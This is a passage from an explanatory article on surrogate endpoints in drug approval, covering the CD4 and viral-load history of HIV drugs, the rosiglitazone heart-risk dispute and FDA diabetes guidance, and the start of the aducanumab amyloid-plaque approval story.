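Paul Leber, who directed the FDA's own division for neuropharmacological drugs, argued that the proposed rule was inconsistent with the law's requirement of "substantial evidence", according to Pharma Intelligence's *FDA Accelerated Approval Reg Is "Inconsistent" with FD&C Act*. The rule's preamble, in the FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations; Accelerated Approval* (1992), summarises a similar complaint, that if surrogates were unvalidated, the judgment that a drug worked would rest on "belief rather than evidence". Other critics thought the rule unnecessary, because the FDA had already approved didanosine and a related drug, zalcitabine, on CD4 counts without it.

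The FDA replied that the legal standard had not changed. The law did not state a preference for clinical endpoints, and the agency would still have to judge that a drug's effect on the surrogate was important enough to outweigh the risks. The FDA also pointed out that it had long approved drugs for high blood pressure and high cholesterol on surrogate markers, although BioWorld had described didanosine as the first drug approved this way. For the blood pressure and cholesterol drugs, the agency had very good evidence linking the surrogate to the outcome, but under the new rule it would accept weaker evidence.

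The FDA acknowledged the danger and cited CAST as perhaps the most noteworthy example. It responded by requiring confirmatory trials and creating a fast procedure for withdrawing drugs that failed them. It had not needed these powers for didanosine and zalcitabine, because their clinical trials were nearly complete, a government institute was overseeing the trials, and both companies had agreed in advance to withdraw their drugs quickly if necessary. The FDA wrote the rule for drugs whose makers might be less cooperative or whose trials might be further from finishing.

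### The Concorde trial

Four months after the FDA published the rule, researchers in Britain, Ireland and France reported the first results of Concorde, which cast doubt on the CD4 count as a surrogate endpoint. The trial tested whether people with HIV but no symptoms should start zidovudine at once or wait. Between October 1988 and October 1991 they randomly assigned 877 people to take zidovudine immediately and 872 to take a placebo until they developed AIDS or the milder illness that often precedes it. Neither the participants nor their doctors knew who was taking the drug.

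In October 1989, after US researchers stopped a similar trial early, the Concorde investigators began to let doctors prescribe zidovudine to participants whose CD4 counts stayed low. Even so, before they became ill, people in the immediate group spent 81 percent of the time on zidovudine, compared with 16 percent in the deferred group. Median follow-up was 3.3 years.

| | Immediate zidovudine (877 people) | Deferred zidovudine (872 people) |
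|---|---|---|
| Median change in CD4 cells per microlitre at three months | +20 | −9 |
| AIDS or death | 176 | 171 |
| Deaths | 96 | 76 |
| Estimated survival at three years | 92% | 94% |

The gap of about 30 CD4 cells lasted for at least three years and was very unlikely to be due to chance, but the immediate group did not live longer. More people died in that group, but this does not show that zidovudine killed people. The ratio of death rates was 1.26, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.93 to 1.70, and reviewers judged that 22 of the deaths, 15 of them in the immediate group, probably had nothing to do with HIV or the drug. The results made it unlikely that immediate treatment reduced deaths by more than 9 percent. In Concorde, the surrogate improved but the expected benefit did not follow, so the trial was not a surrogate paradox like CAST.

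If the investigators had used a fall in CD4 count as their endpoint, they would have found a significant benefit and might have stopped the trial early with what the Concorde Coordinating Committee called a false-positive result. They also suspected that doctors were more likely to diagnose milder illness in patients with low counts, which would favour any drug that raised the count. So they put little weight on an apparent delay in milder illness, which showed up in the first year and then disappeared.

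The investigators could not explain why higher counts had not helped. Zidovudine might have moved poorly functioning CD4 cells into the blood, or the increase might have been too small and brief to matter. They did not dispute that CD4 counts predict which patients will become ill.

People in Concorde's deferred group could take zidovudine when they became ill, so the trial did not show that the drug was useless. Its results were also consistent with those of the shorter American trials, which had found that zidovudine delayed progression over about a year. *Immediate versus deferred zidovudine (AZT)*, by Darbyshire, Foulkes and colleagues, likewise describes the trials in people with few or no symptoms as showing a short-term delay in progression but no improvement in survival. Several of these researchers had worked on Concorde. Representatives of the Wellcome Foundation, which supplied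 the drug and helped to fund Concorde, sat on the trial's coordinating committee and declined to endorse its report.

### How researchers tested viral load

In the 1990s, new laboratory tests allowed researchers to accurately measure a patient's viral load, the amount of HIV's genetic material (RNA) in the blood. According to *Plasma Viral Load Testing in the Management of HIV Infection*, viral load strongly predicted how the disease would progress. The CD4 count did too, but Concorde had shown that predicting progression was not enough to make a marker a reliable surrogate. The FDA needed to know whether patients did better when a drug lowered their viral load.

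Scientists from the FDA, universities and drug companies compared changes in viral load during treatment with later cases of AIDS and death, using trials with more than 5,000 patients in total. Researchers measure these changes in powers of ten, or logs, so a fall of half a log leaves about a third of the virus. Murray, Elashoff and colleagues (1999), in *The use of plasma HIV RNA as a study endpoint*, found that even a fall of about half a log, roughly as large as the test's own variability, was associated with a lower risk of AIDS or death. Larger and longer-lasting falls were associated with still lower risks. According to FDA's *Antiretroviral Drugs Using Plasma HIV RNA Measurements* (2002), the relationship held across different drug regimens, in patients with and without earlier treatment, and at different starting levels of virus and CD4 cells.

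Murray and colleagues combined the treatment groups for most of these analyses, so they were largely comparing patients whose viral load fell a lot with patients whose viral load fell a little. These patients may also have differed in other ways, just as the CAST patients who responded to a drug may have had healthier hearts. A harder test is whether, across randomised trials, the treatment that lowered viral load more also prevented more AIDS and death.

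Viral load also did fairly well on that test. In 16 randomised trials of drugs in zidovudine's class, each tenfold fall in a patient's viral load by week 24 went with a 51 percent lower risk of AIDS or death on average, and a one-third rise in CD4 count went with a 20 percent lower risk. Larger differences between randomised treatments in either measure went with larger differences in AIDS and death, but only the CD4 count still predicted the outcome when researchers considered the two together. Comparisons with similar changes in these measures could also have different results for patients.

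In July 1997 the FDA asked its advisers whether a lasting reduction in viral load was evidence of clinical benefit. The FDA later wrote that the advisers had found such reductions "highly predictive of meaningful clinical benefit". But according to Pink Sheet's report of the meeting, the members agreed that a lower viral load predicted benefit but did not go as far as calling it evidence of clinical outcomes. Fred Valentine, a consultant to the committee, said he was "just hung up on a laboratory change equaling clinical benefit", although the correlation convinced him.

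The advisers nevertheless accepted the FDA's proposal for two standards. A company could win accelerated approval by showing that its drug helped reduce viral load over about 24 weeks, and traditional approval by showing that the reduction lasted at least 48 weeks. The advisers also wanted changes in CD4 counts to be consistent with changes in viral load. The new standards changed what counted as confirming a drug's benefit. Bristol-Myers Squibb had to show that patients on didanosine did better, whereas later companies could confirm a short reduction in viral load with a longer one.

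### Why viral load was the better surrogate

Viral load measures the cause of AIDS, while the CD4 count measures part of the damage. A treatment can raise the count without affecting the virus, as interleukin-2 did in people with HIV.

Researchers still needed outcome data to validate viral load, even though it was close to the cause of the disease. The FDA had continued to require trials with clinical endpoints for traditional approval of HIV drugs, so they had thousands of suitable patients in whom to check viral load against AIDS and death. People with advanced disease also got worse quickly, so a wrong prediction would soon be obvious. Because the drugs all worked by stopping the virus from multiplying, evidence from one was a reasonable guide to the next.

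The evidence is weaker outside those conditions. In his talk for the Institute of Medicine, Fleming said that an undetectable viral load for a year was probably a pretty reliable surrogate for AIDS and death in patients with CD4 counts below 150. He thought it was a much more complicated question whether viral load could predict the long-term prognosis of newly infected people. Viral load also does not measure side effects. According to the FDA, most accelerated approvals of HIV drugs up to 2002 had safety data from at least 400 to 500 patients treated for about six months. A study of that size and length has a reasonable chance of detecting a side effect that occurs in one patient in 100, but could easily miss side effects that are rarer or take longer to appear.

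### What waiting would have cost

BIO (2022), the trade association for biotechnology companies, credits surrogate endpoints with saving the lives of HIV patients. The number of lives saved is hard to estimate, partly because some patients could get drugs before approval through special access programmes.

The time saved is easier to estimate. According to BioWorld, the FDA approved didanosine in 180 days, when a review normally took 20 months or more. That saved at least 14 months, but much of the saving came from faster work at the agency, not from the surrogate. Preliminary clinical results arrived about six months after approval, so waiting for them would have delayed the drug by at least that long. In the meantime, patients who could not take zidovudine or no longer responded to it would have had no other approved drug.

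Clinical results take longer to arrive when patients are less ill. Zidovudine's effect on deaths among very ill patients was visible after an average of four months, while the Concorde trial, whose patients were still well, took four and a half years from first enrolment to first results. A surrogate therefore saves the most time in patients who are still well, but its errors also take longest to discover in them.

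By the late 1990s, trials that measured deaths had become much harder to run. Doctors were treating patients with combinations of drugs, and CDC's *Report of the NIH Panel to Define Principles of Therapy* describes dramatic decreases in infections, hospital stays and deaths. With so few patients becoming ill, the FDA concluded that requiring a clinical endpoint trial for every traditional approval was neither necessary nor feasible.

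Doctors can also harm patients by acting on a surrogate too soon. Before the Concorde trial, American recommendations favoured zidovudine for all symptom-free people with CD4 counts between 200 and 500. In the trial, 99 people in the immediate-treatment group stopped taking their capsules because of adverse events, compared with 38 in the deferred group, and the immediate group did not live longer. The argument that waiting harms patients was strong for didanosine in 1991, when patients were dying without an alternative and clinical results were months away. It was much weaker for healthy people with HIV who could safely wait to start zidovudine.

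## Rosiglitazone: lower blood sugar and the question of heart attacks

Rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia, is a pill for type 2 diabetes. The FDA approved it in 1999 on evidence that it lowers blood sugar. In 2007 two researchers reported that it might also raise the risk of a heart attack by about 40 percent, and regulators later restricted the drug in the United States and suspended it in Europe. Researchers agree that it causes heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly for the body's needs, but they still disagree about whether it causes heart attacks.

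### What HbA1c predicts

In type 2 diabetes, the body responds poorly to insulin, the hormone that moves sugar out of the blood. Blood sugar changes with every meal, so doctors also measure HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin (the oxygen-carrying protein in red blood cells) that has sugar attached to it. Red blood cells live for about three months, so HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months.

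Years of high blood sugar damage small blood vessels, which can lead to blindness and kidney failure. Diabetes is also associated with disease of the large vessels, which causes heart attacks and strokes. HbA1c is a good surrogate for the small-vessel damage. According to FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), a guidance for drug companies, a large trial in type 1 diabetes showed conclusively that tight control of blood sugar reduces damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves. The guidance also cites compelling data that tight control reduces small-vessel disease in type 2. Lowering HbA1c also relieves the immediate symptoms of high blood sugar.

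The evidence for large vessels was much weaker. Nissen and Wolski (2007), in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death*, described the effect of lower blood sugar on large-vessel disease as unpredictable and noted that cardiovascular disease causes more than 65 percent of deaths among people with diabetes. The FDA was therefore approving diabetes drugs based on a surrogate that poorly predicted their effect on the main cause of death in these patients.

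### The 1999 approval

Rosiglitazone received traditional approval because the FDA accepted a reduction in HbA1c as sufficient evidence that a diabetes drug worked. GlaxoSmithKline therefore did not have to run the confirmatory trial that accelerated approval would have required. Five of the trials submitted to the FDA's advisers in March 1999 had assigned 1,967 patients to rosiglitazone and 793 to other treatments. As Nissen and Wolski pointed out, the early trials were too small to show how the drug affected the complications of diabetes.

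When European regulators authorised rosiglitazone in 2000, they requested a long-term trial of its effects on the heart and blood vessels, partly because they knew that drugs of its class, the thiazolidinediones, made patients retain fluid and might cause heart failure. The trial, called RECORD, took most of the decade.

There were other warnings in the meantime. According to its label, rosiglitazone raised LDL cholesterol by an average of 18.6 percent compared with placebo. In 2005 Steven Nissen and colleagues published an analysis of muraglitazar, an experimental drug that acts partly on the same receptor. According to FDA (2018), a background paper for the agency's advisers, 35 of 2,374 patients on muraglitazar died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 9 of 1,351 in the control groups. Muraglitazar never reached the market. In 2006 GlaxoSmithKline gave regulators a combined analysis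 of its own trials, which suggested that rosiglitazone increased myocardial ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle.

### The 2007 meta-analysis

Nissen and Kathy Wolski, both at the Cleveland Clinic, worked from summaries in FDA documents, published papers and GlaxoSmithKline's online trial registry, without access to individual patients' records. They screened 116 trials and found 48 that lasted more than 24 weeks and had a suitable randomised control group. They excluded six in which nobody had a heart attack or died of cardiovascular causes, which left 42.

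They found an odds ratio of 1.43 for heart attack (95 percent confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98) and 1.64 for cardiovascular death (0.98 to 2.74). An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups, and for rare events a ratio of 1.43 means roughly a 43 percent higher risk. The interval for deaths just includes 1, so that result fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

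In the raw counts, however, the rate of heart attacks was slightly lower on rosiglitazone (86 of 15,560 patients, or 0.55 percent) than in the control groups (72 of 12,283, or 0.59 percent). But adding up the patients mixes trials of different lengths and designs. In ADOPT, a large trial of how long several drugs kept blood sugar under control, about twice as many patients took the comparison drugs as took rosiglitazone. The smaller trials together had more patients on rosiglitazone than in the control groups. A long trial with many control patients adds heart attacks to the control total for reasons unrelated to the drug. Nissen and Wolski avoided this problem by comparing the groups within each trial and then combining the comparisons.

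Their paper had an immediate effect. In July 2007 an FDA advisory panel voted 20 to 3 that the evidence pointed to an increased risk, according to *Thiazolidinediones*, a review of the drug class. The FDA added a boxed warning about myocardial ischaemia to the label that year, according to *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes*.

### Objections to the method

Nissen and Wolski acknowledged many of the weaknesses themselves. Most of the trials were not designed to study the heart, and most had no central committee to check whether reported heart attacks were real. With so few events, reclassifying a handful could change the result.

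Statisticians also disagreed about how to combine trials with so few events. Nissen and Wolski's method cannot use trials in which neither group had an event, so they left those out, although such trials are some evidence that the drug is safe. *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk*, another review, reports that the increase in heart attacks was no longer statistically significant when researchers re-analysed the data with other corrections, some of them arguably more appropriate. However, all the meta-analyses it covers tended towards a higher risk.

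Patient dropout also complicates the comparison. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* describes a larger set of 54 rosiglitazone trials presented to the FDA in 2010. In two-thirds of them, control patients were more likely to drop out than rosiglitazone patients. If researchers stopped recording events when patients left, they followed the rosiglitazone patients for longer and would have counted more heart attacks among them even if the drug were harmless.

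According to *Rosiglitazone*, Nissen and Wolski's finding had support from a re-analysis of the trials by several statistical methods and from meta-analyses by the manufacturer, the FDA, the Cochrane Collaboration and two independent groups. But these groups drew on many of the same trials, so a bias in those trials would have misled all of them. In 2010 Nissen and Wolski repeated their analysis with 56 trials and 35,531 patients. They again found more heart attacks, an estimated increase of 28 to 39 percent, but this time no increase in cardiovascular deaths (Medical Xpress, 2010).

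### RECORD

RECORD was the only large trial designed to test how rosiglitazone affected the heart. Home, Pocock and colleagues reported the final results in *Rosiglitazone evaluated for cardiovascular outcomes in oral agent combination therapy* (2009). The trial enrolled 4,447 patients whose blood sugar was still too high on one standard drug, either metformin or a sulfonylurea. The investigators randomly assigned 2,220 to add rosiglitazone and 2,227 to take metformin and a sulfonylurea together, and followed both groups for an average of 5.5 years.

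The main endpoint was a cardiovascular death or any hospital admission for cardiovascular disease. The investigators tested for non-inferiority, meaning that rosiglitazone did not increase the rate of these events by more than 20 percent. Rosiglitazone met this standard: 321 patients taking it had an event, compared with 323 in the control group. Results for the individual outcomes varied more. A hazard ratio compares how fast events occur in two groups, and as with an odds ratio, 1 means no difference.

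| Outcome in RECORD | Hazard ratio, rosiglitazone against control | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular death or admission | 0.99 | 0.85–1.16 |
| Cardiovascular death | 0.84 | 0.59–1.18 |
| Heart attack | 1.14 | 0.80–1.63 |
| Stroke | 0.72 | 0.49–1.06 |
| Heart failure (death or admission) | 2.10 | 1.35–3.27 |

The result for heart attacks did not settle the dispute. The confidence interval runs from a 20 percent decrease to a 63 percent increase, so it includes both no effect and the 43 percent increase that Nissen and Wolski had estimated. Home and colleagues called the evidence on heart attacks inconclusive. Far fewer cardiovascular events occurred than they had expected, so the trial had less statistical power than planned.

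RECORD was also open-label, so doctors knew which patients were taking rosiglitazone. The committee that judged the reported events did not know, but it saw only what doctors sent it, and a doctor's opinion of the drug might affect which chest pains got reported. Home and colleagues replied that inspections in some countries had found no sign of biased reporting. Patients on rosiglitazone also took more statins, which prevent heart attacks, though the researchers calculated that this could have lowered the hazard ratio by no more than 2 percent. GlaxoSmithKline paid for the trial, and two of the named authors worked for the company.

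Rosiglitazone does, however, clearly raise the risk of heart failure. In RECORD, 61 patients on rosiglitazone died of heart failure or went into hospital with it, compared with 29 in the control group. That is about one extra case for every 385 patients treated for a year. A 2007 meta-analysis of four trials also found that rosiglitazone doubled the risk, and the drug tends to make patients retain fluid, which could plausibly explain the effect. Rosiglitazone also increased bone fractures, mainly in women. After five years, patients on rosiglitazone had lower HbA1c than the control group, so anyone judging the treatments by this surrogate would have preferred rosiglitazone even though it caused more heart failure.

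### Restricted in 2010, released in 2013

In July 2010 the FDA's advisers reviewed RECORD and the other evidence. Later that year the FDA restricted how doctors could prescribe rosiglitazone and how pharmacies could dispense it, while European regulators suspended it. The drug also left the market in India, New Zealand and South Africa in 2010 and 2011, according to *Diabetes treatments and risk of heart failure, cardiovascular disease*. Regulators reached different decisions from much the same data, which is unsurprising because the estimates were so imprecise and doctors could prescribe other diabetes drugs.

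The FDA also required GlaxoSmithKline to pay for an independent review of the events in RECORD. As Lopes (2013) describes, the Duke Clinical Research Institute searched for all deaths and suspected heart attacks or strokes without knowing which treatment each patient had received. Researchers went back to the trial sites for missing documents and information about patients who had dropped out. They then judged the events again and compared their results with the originals.

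The new review closely matched the old one. At a meeting in June 2013, most of the FDA's advisers agreed that the hazard ratios from the different analyses were consistent and that rosiglitazone did not increase deaths, according to Healio (2013). That November, the FDA told GlaxoSmithKline to remove the prescribing and dispensing restrictions. The American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013) quotes the agency as saying that "our level of concern is considerably reduced" and reports its explanation that the data did not confirm the signal from 2007.

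The review made it much less likely that biased or careless classification had hidden a large danger in RECORD. But the trial was still too small to rule out a moderate increase in heart attacks. It also compared rosiglitazone with metformin and sulfonylureas, so it did not measure the drug's risk against no treatment. When the FDA lifted the restrictions, it also dropped its requirement that the company run a further clinical trial. Only a larger trial was likely to resolve the question, and by then few people had a reason to pay for one.

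### ACCORD and the surrogate itself

Rosiglitazone's harms might have nothing to do with blood sugar. If so, they would be specific to that drug and wouldn't show whether lowering HbA1c is good for the heart. ACCORD, a randomised trial published in 2008, tested the effect of lowering HbA1c more directly, by comparing two blood sugar targets instead of two drugs. Doctors treated one group of patients intensively, aiming for an HbA1c of 6 percent or less, and the other group to a standard target of 7 to 7.9 percent.

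Patients in the intensive group were aiming for a better value of the surrogate, but more of them died. According to the FDA's background paper, there were 257 deaths in that group and 203 in the standard group, a hazard ratio of 1.22 (95 percent confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46). The main endpoint, which was a non-fatal heart attack, a non-fatal stroke or cardiovascular death, occurred slightly less often in the intensive group (352 patients against 371), but the difference could have been due to chance.

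This is stronger evidence against relying on HbA1c than anything in the rosiglitazone dispute, but it has limits. Reaching a very low blood sugar target takes more treatment, so the extra deaths might have come from the drugs, from episodes in which blood sugar fell too low, or from something else about intensive treatment. CAST left a similar doubt about suppressing extra heartbeats. ACCORD also tested only one range of HbA1c in one kind of patient. Its results do not show that a patient with an HbA1c of 10 percent should stay there, and they do not contradict the evidence that better control protects the eyes and kidneys.

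The worry was much older than ACCORD. In 1970 a group of American universities reported that patients on a fixed dose of tolbutamide, a sulfonylurea, had died of cardiovascular causes at about two and a half times the rate of patients treated with diet alone. Total deaths did not increase significantly. The FDA nevertheless kept approving diabetes drugs for nearly four decades without routinely asking for trials large enough to measure cardiovascular harm.

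### The 2008 guidance

In July 2008 the FDA asked its advisers what to do about cardiovascular risk, and in December it issued the guidance mentioned above. The agency kept HbA1c as the measure of whether a diabetes drug worked, but recommended that every new type 2 diabetes drug also be tested separately for harm to the heart, even if it had shown no sign of such harm.

The test used the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the drug's cardiovascular risk compared with the control group:

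- If the upper bound was 1.8 or more, the company needed more data before applying for approval.
- If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug but would generally require another trial afterwards to bring the bound below 1.3.
- If it was already below 1.3, the company generally did not need a further trial.

The FDA warned that passing the first test, an upper bound below 1.8, might not be enough. An estimated risk ratio of 1.5, for example, would still not be reassuring.

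An upper bound puts the burden of proof on the company. Under the older approach, a small trial that found no significant increase in heart attacks looked reassuring, although it might have been too small to find one. Under the new approach a small trial fails, because its confidence interval is too wide. The number of events needed follows from a standard formula. If a drug has no effect on risk, patients are split equally between two groups, and the company wants a 90 percent chance of passing, the trial needs about

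4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ (ln *B*)²

events, where *B* is the upper bound to be ruled out and ln is the natural logarithm. For a bound of 1.8 this gives about 122 events, and for 1.3 about 610. By comparison, the FDA's reviewers had counted only 18 cardiovascular events in the original trials of alogliptin, a diabetes drug under review in 2008. Even if 18 events divide equally between two groups of the same size, the upper bound is about 2.5.

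The FDA also asked the companies to enrol older and sicker patients, follow them for longer than the usual three to six months, and have an independent committee judge cardiovascular events without knowing who took the drug. These events had to include heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. The guidance did not list heart failure among them, although companies could add other endpoints.

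Rosiglitazone would probably have met the standard on the RECORD data. Its hazard ratio for heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death combined was 0.93, with an upper bound of 1.15, below the limit of 1.3. A drug that doubled the risk of heart failure could therefore have passed a demanding safety test. Similarly, an AI model that gives little help with biological weapons might still help people break into computer systems.

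### What the outcome trials found

By October 2018 companies had completed outcome trials of eight drugs under the guidance. These trials recorded far more events than the original ones. For saxagliptin the number rose from 40 to 1,222, for liraglutide from 38 to 1,302, and for alogliptin from 18 to 621. None of the eight found an increase in the main cardiovascular outcomes.

Some trials found benefits that the companies had not needed to show. Liraglutide, semaglutide, empagliflozin and canagliflozin all reduced major cardiovascular events. The FDA later approved empagliflozin and liraglutide for reducing cardiovascular risk, as RAPS reported. Semaglutide's trial, with 3,297 patients, was designed only to rule out the 1.8 bound before approval, but it found a significant reduction in these events.

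HbA1c would not have shown which drugs reduce cardiovascular events, since all eight lower blood sugar. Lixisenatide and weekly exenatide showed no clear reduction in these events, although they belong to the same class as liraglutide and semaglutide. Doctors in the trials could also give other diabetes drugs to patients in either group, which would tend to narrow the difference in blood sugar, so the benefits probably came largely from other effects of the drugs. The FDA cautioned that some of the differences between drugs might be due to differences in the trials' length and in how ill their patients were.

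The trials also found harms outside the main outcomes. *Saxagliptin and cardiovascular outcomes in patients with type 2 diabetes mellitus* (2013) found that the drug improved blood sugar control and did not change the rate of heart attacks and strokes, but increased hospital admissions for heart failure. The alogliptin trial found an increase of similar size that was not statistically significant. *Effect of sitagliptin on cardiovascular outcomes in type 2 diabetes* (2015) found no increase in these admissions with a third drug of the same class (hazard ratio 1.00). Trials of canagliflozin found more amputations. Researchers discovered these problems because they followed thousands of patients and recorded their outcomes, including ones for which the FDA had set no limit.

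This knowledge took many patients and several years to obtain. The saxagliptin trial alone enrolled 16,492 people and followed them for a median of 2.1 years. Semaglutide's trial was smaller, but before the drug could reach the market, the trial had to continue until at least 122 events had occurred and every patient had been in it for two years. Companies had to run such trials even for drugs with no warning sign. Eight trials had found no drug that raised the risk of heart attack and stroke, so the case for the guidance looks weaker if its only aim was to find dangerous drugs. It looks much better if the unexpected benefits count, though the FDA had not written the guidance to find them.

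### The 2020 revision

In March 2020 the FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance and proposed a replacement, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020). Companies would no longer have to rule out a fixed degree of cardiovascular risk for every drug. The agency's advisers had said that requirements after approval should depend on warning signs found during a drug's development. They also wanted safety data on more than heart attacks and strokes.

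In the draft, the FDA instead recommends studying a larger and more varied set of patients before approval. The main trials should include at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the new drug, with 1,500 patients treated for at least a year and 500 for at least two. They should also include at least 600 patients with cardiovascular disease, 600 over 65 and 500 with moderate to severe kidney disease, though a patient can count in more than one of these groups. The FDA still labels the document a draft.

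The new approach covers more kinds of harm but would measure each one less precisely. At the rates seen in RECORD, 4,000 patient-years on rosiglitazone would produce about ten extra cases of heart failure, which reviewers might well notice because the number of cases would double. There would be only about three extra heart attacks, too few to distinguish from chance. A company following the 2020 draft could bring a drug like rosiglitazone to market without establishing whether it raises the risk of heart attacks, unless something else in its trials prompted the FDA to ask for more data.

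## Aducanumab: approval on amyloid plaque

In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, because it removed amyloid plaque from the brain. Plaque had much less support as a surrogate endpoint than blood sugar had when the FDA approved rosiglitazone. Biogen had already run two large trials with a clinical endpoint. The drug cleared plaque in both, but treated patients declined more slowly in only one. Two later drugs of the same kind did slow the disease slightly, though researchers still disagree about whether patients would notice the difference.

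### The amyloid hypothesis

Amyloid beta is a protein fragment that clumps into plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, sometimes decades before symptoms appear. According to the amyloid hypothesis, this build-up drives the disease by poisoning nerve cells and leading a second protein, tau, to form tangles, until the cells die. If that is right, a drug that removes amyloid should slow the loss of memory and other abilities.

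Even if the hypothesis is true, plaque could be a poor surrogate. Amyloid might start the disease but matter little once other damage is under way, in which case removing it from patients who already have symptoms would come too late.

In the first large trials of antibodies against amyloid, the drugs did not slow patients' decline. Budd Haeberlein, Aisen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer’s Disease* that those antibodies also failed to reduce plaque, and that some participants had no amyloid in their brains to begin with. The trials therefore provided little evidence about what happens when a drug does clear plaque.

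Newer antibodies, including aducanumab, cleared a lot of amyloid plaque. In PRIME, an early trial, patients who took higher doses of aducanumab for longer lost more plaque and also seemed to decline more slowly, although the researchers measured clinical decline only as an exploratory endpoint.

### EMERGE and ENGAGE

In 2015 Biogen began two trials of identical design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, at 348 sites in 20 countries. The trials enrolled people aged 50 to 85 who had mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia and whose scans showed amyloid. Participants were randomly assigned to a low dose of aducanumab, a high dose or a placebo, and received an infusion every four weeks for 76 weeks.

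The main endpoint was the change after 78 weeks on the Clinical Dementia Rating–Sum of Boxes (CDR-SB). As *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease* explains, a clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows the patient, then rates six areas, such as memory, judgment and personal care, from 0 (no impairment) to 3 (severe). The total runs from 0 to 18. Biogen expected patients on placebo to worsen by about 2 points and designed the trials to detect a benefit of half a point.

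The protocol included an interim check for futility. Once about half of the participants had had time to finish, statisticians calculated the probability that each dose would show a significant benefit at the end of each trial. The trials would count as futile if this probability was below 20 percent for every dose in both trials. They met that condition, and Biogen stopped them on 21 March 2019.

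The statisticians had pooled the two trials to predict how the remaining patients would do, assuming that the drug worked about equally well in both. But in the interim results, patients on the high dose had declined 18 percent less than those on placebo in EMERGE and 15 percent more in ENGAGE. Researchers later repeated the calculation for each trial separately. It gave the high dose a 59 percent chance of success in EMERGE and none in ENGAGE, so by this method the trials were not futile.

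Six months after the stop, Biogen announced that EMERGE had succeeded after all. The final analysis used all the data collected before the stop was announced in March, which included 65 percent more observations than the interim check had used.

| High dose compared with placebo | EMERGE (1,638 patients) | ENGAGE (1,647 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in decline on the CDR-SB (negative favours the drug) | −0.39 | +0.03 |
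| 95% confidence interval | −0.69 to −0.09 | −0.26 to 0.33 |
| Difference in plaque signal on scans | −0.278 | −0.232 |
| High-dose patients whose scans fell below a proposed cut-off for amyloid | 48% | 31% |
| High-dose patients with brain swelling or fluid on scans | 35% | 36% |

The patient numbers cover all three groups. The researchers measured plaque in only about a third of the participants. In EMERGE, patients on placebo got worse by 1.74 points and those on the high dose by 1.35, or 22 percent less. The high dose also did better than placebo on all three secondary measures of thinking and daily life in EMERGE, but it did not significantly improve any of them in ENGAGE.

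### Why the trials disagreed

Biogen attributed the trials' different results to dosing. About two-thirds of the participants carried APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease and made brain swelling on aducanumab more likely. At first the investigators gave carriers in the high-dose group a lower target dose than other patients. Biogen raised the carriers' target in March 2017, when ENGAGE had enrolled about 200 more people than EMERGE, so the change affected fewer patients in ENGAGE. According to *Disease-modifying treatments in Alzheimer's disease*, 29 percent of patients in EMERGE and 22 percent in ENGAGE reached full dosing.

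That difference looks too small to explain the results. If the whole benefit in EMERGE came from the patients who reached full dosing, the same benefit per fully dosed patient would have produced a gain of about 0.30 points in ENGAGE. In fact, the high-dose group in ENGAGE did very slightly worse than placebo and the low-dose group did a little better, so the larger dose did not bring a larger benefit there.

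A review, *Monoclonal Antibody Treatments for Alzheimer's Disease*, notes that ENGAGE patients who received at least 14 high doses improved much as patients in EMERGE did. But people who stay on a drug that long may differ from those who stop. Daniel Gibbs, a retired neurologist who has Alzheimer's disease and took part in ENGAGE, called Biogen's after-the-fact analysis "statistically fraught" in a comment published by Alzforum, a news site for Alzheimer's researchers.

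Chance may account for part of the gap. Budd Haeberlein and colleagues, many of whom worked for Biogen, thought a false positive in EMERGE unlikely because its results agreed across endpoints and subgroups. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the endpoints were all measured in the same patients. If the high-dose group happened to contain people who were declining slowly, it would have looked better on every endpoint. A simple average of the two trials gives a benefit of about 0.18 points, less than half of what Biogen had designed each trial to detect.

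The amount of plaque removed explains even less of the difference between the trials' results than the dose does. The reduction in ENGAGE was only 16.5 percent smaller than in EMERGE, but ENGAGE showed no clinical benefit. Patients in EMERGE who lost more plaque tended to do somewhat better, but no such pattern was apparent in ENGAGE. A form of tau in the blood, another possible surrogate, fell slightly more in ENGAGE than in EMERGE. A regulator who had seen only the scans and blood tests would have concluded that both trials succeeded.

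### Swelling and bleeding in the brain

Aducanumab often caused amyloid-related imaging abnormalities (ARIA), which appear on brain scans as swelling, fluid or small bleeds. Roughly a third of high-dose patients had swelling or fluid. The risk depended heavily on genes, and in the two trials combined, 65 percent of high-dose patients with two copies of the APOE4 gene variant had swelling or fluid.

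Most patients with ARIA had no symptoms. Among high-dose patients with ARIA, 20 percent in EMERGE and 29 percent in ENGAGE reported symptoms, usually headache and sometimes confusion or dizziness. About 1.5 percent of all high-dose patients had a serious episode, which could involve seizures or delirium. Nearly all the swelling cleared up during the trials, and nobody died of ARIA.

The side effect also made the trials harder to keep blind. Patients with marked swelling had to pause the infusions and have extra scans, and could guess from this that they were not on placebo. The clinicians who scored the CDR-SB did not know which patients had ARIA, but they relied on interviews with patients and relatives who might. The plaque scan avoids this problem because a patient's expectations don't affect the result.

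### How the FDA reached its decision

In May 2019, two months after the trials stopped, Biogen's head of research, Alfred Sandrock, discussed the data with Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office, at a conference in Philadelphia. In June the agency and the company agreed to analyse the data together. This account comes from the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce's *The High Price of Aduhelm’s Approval* (2022), a staff report based on an 18-month investigation. (Aduhelm was aducanumab's brand name.)

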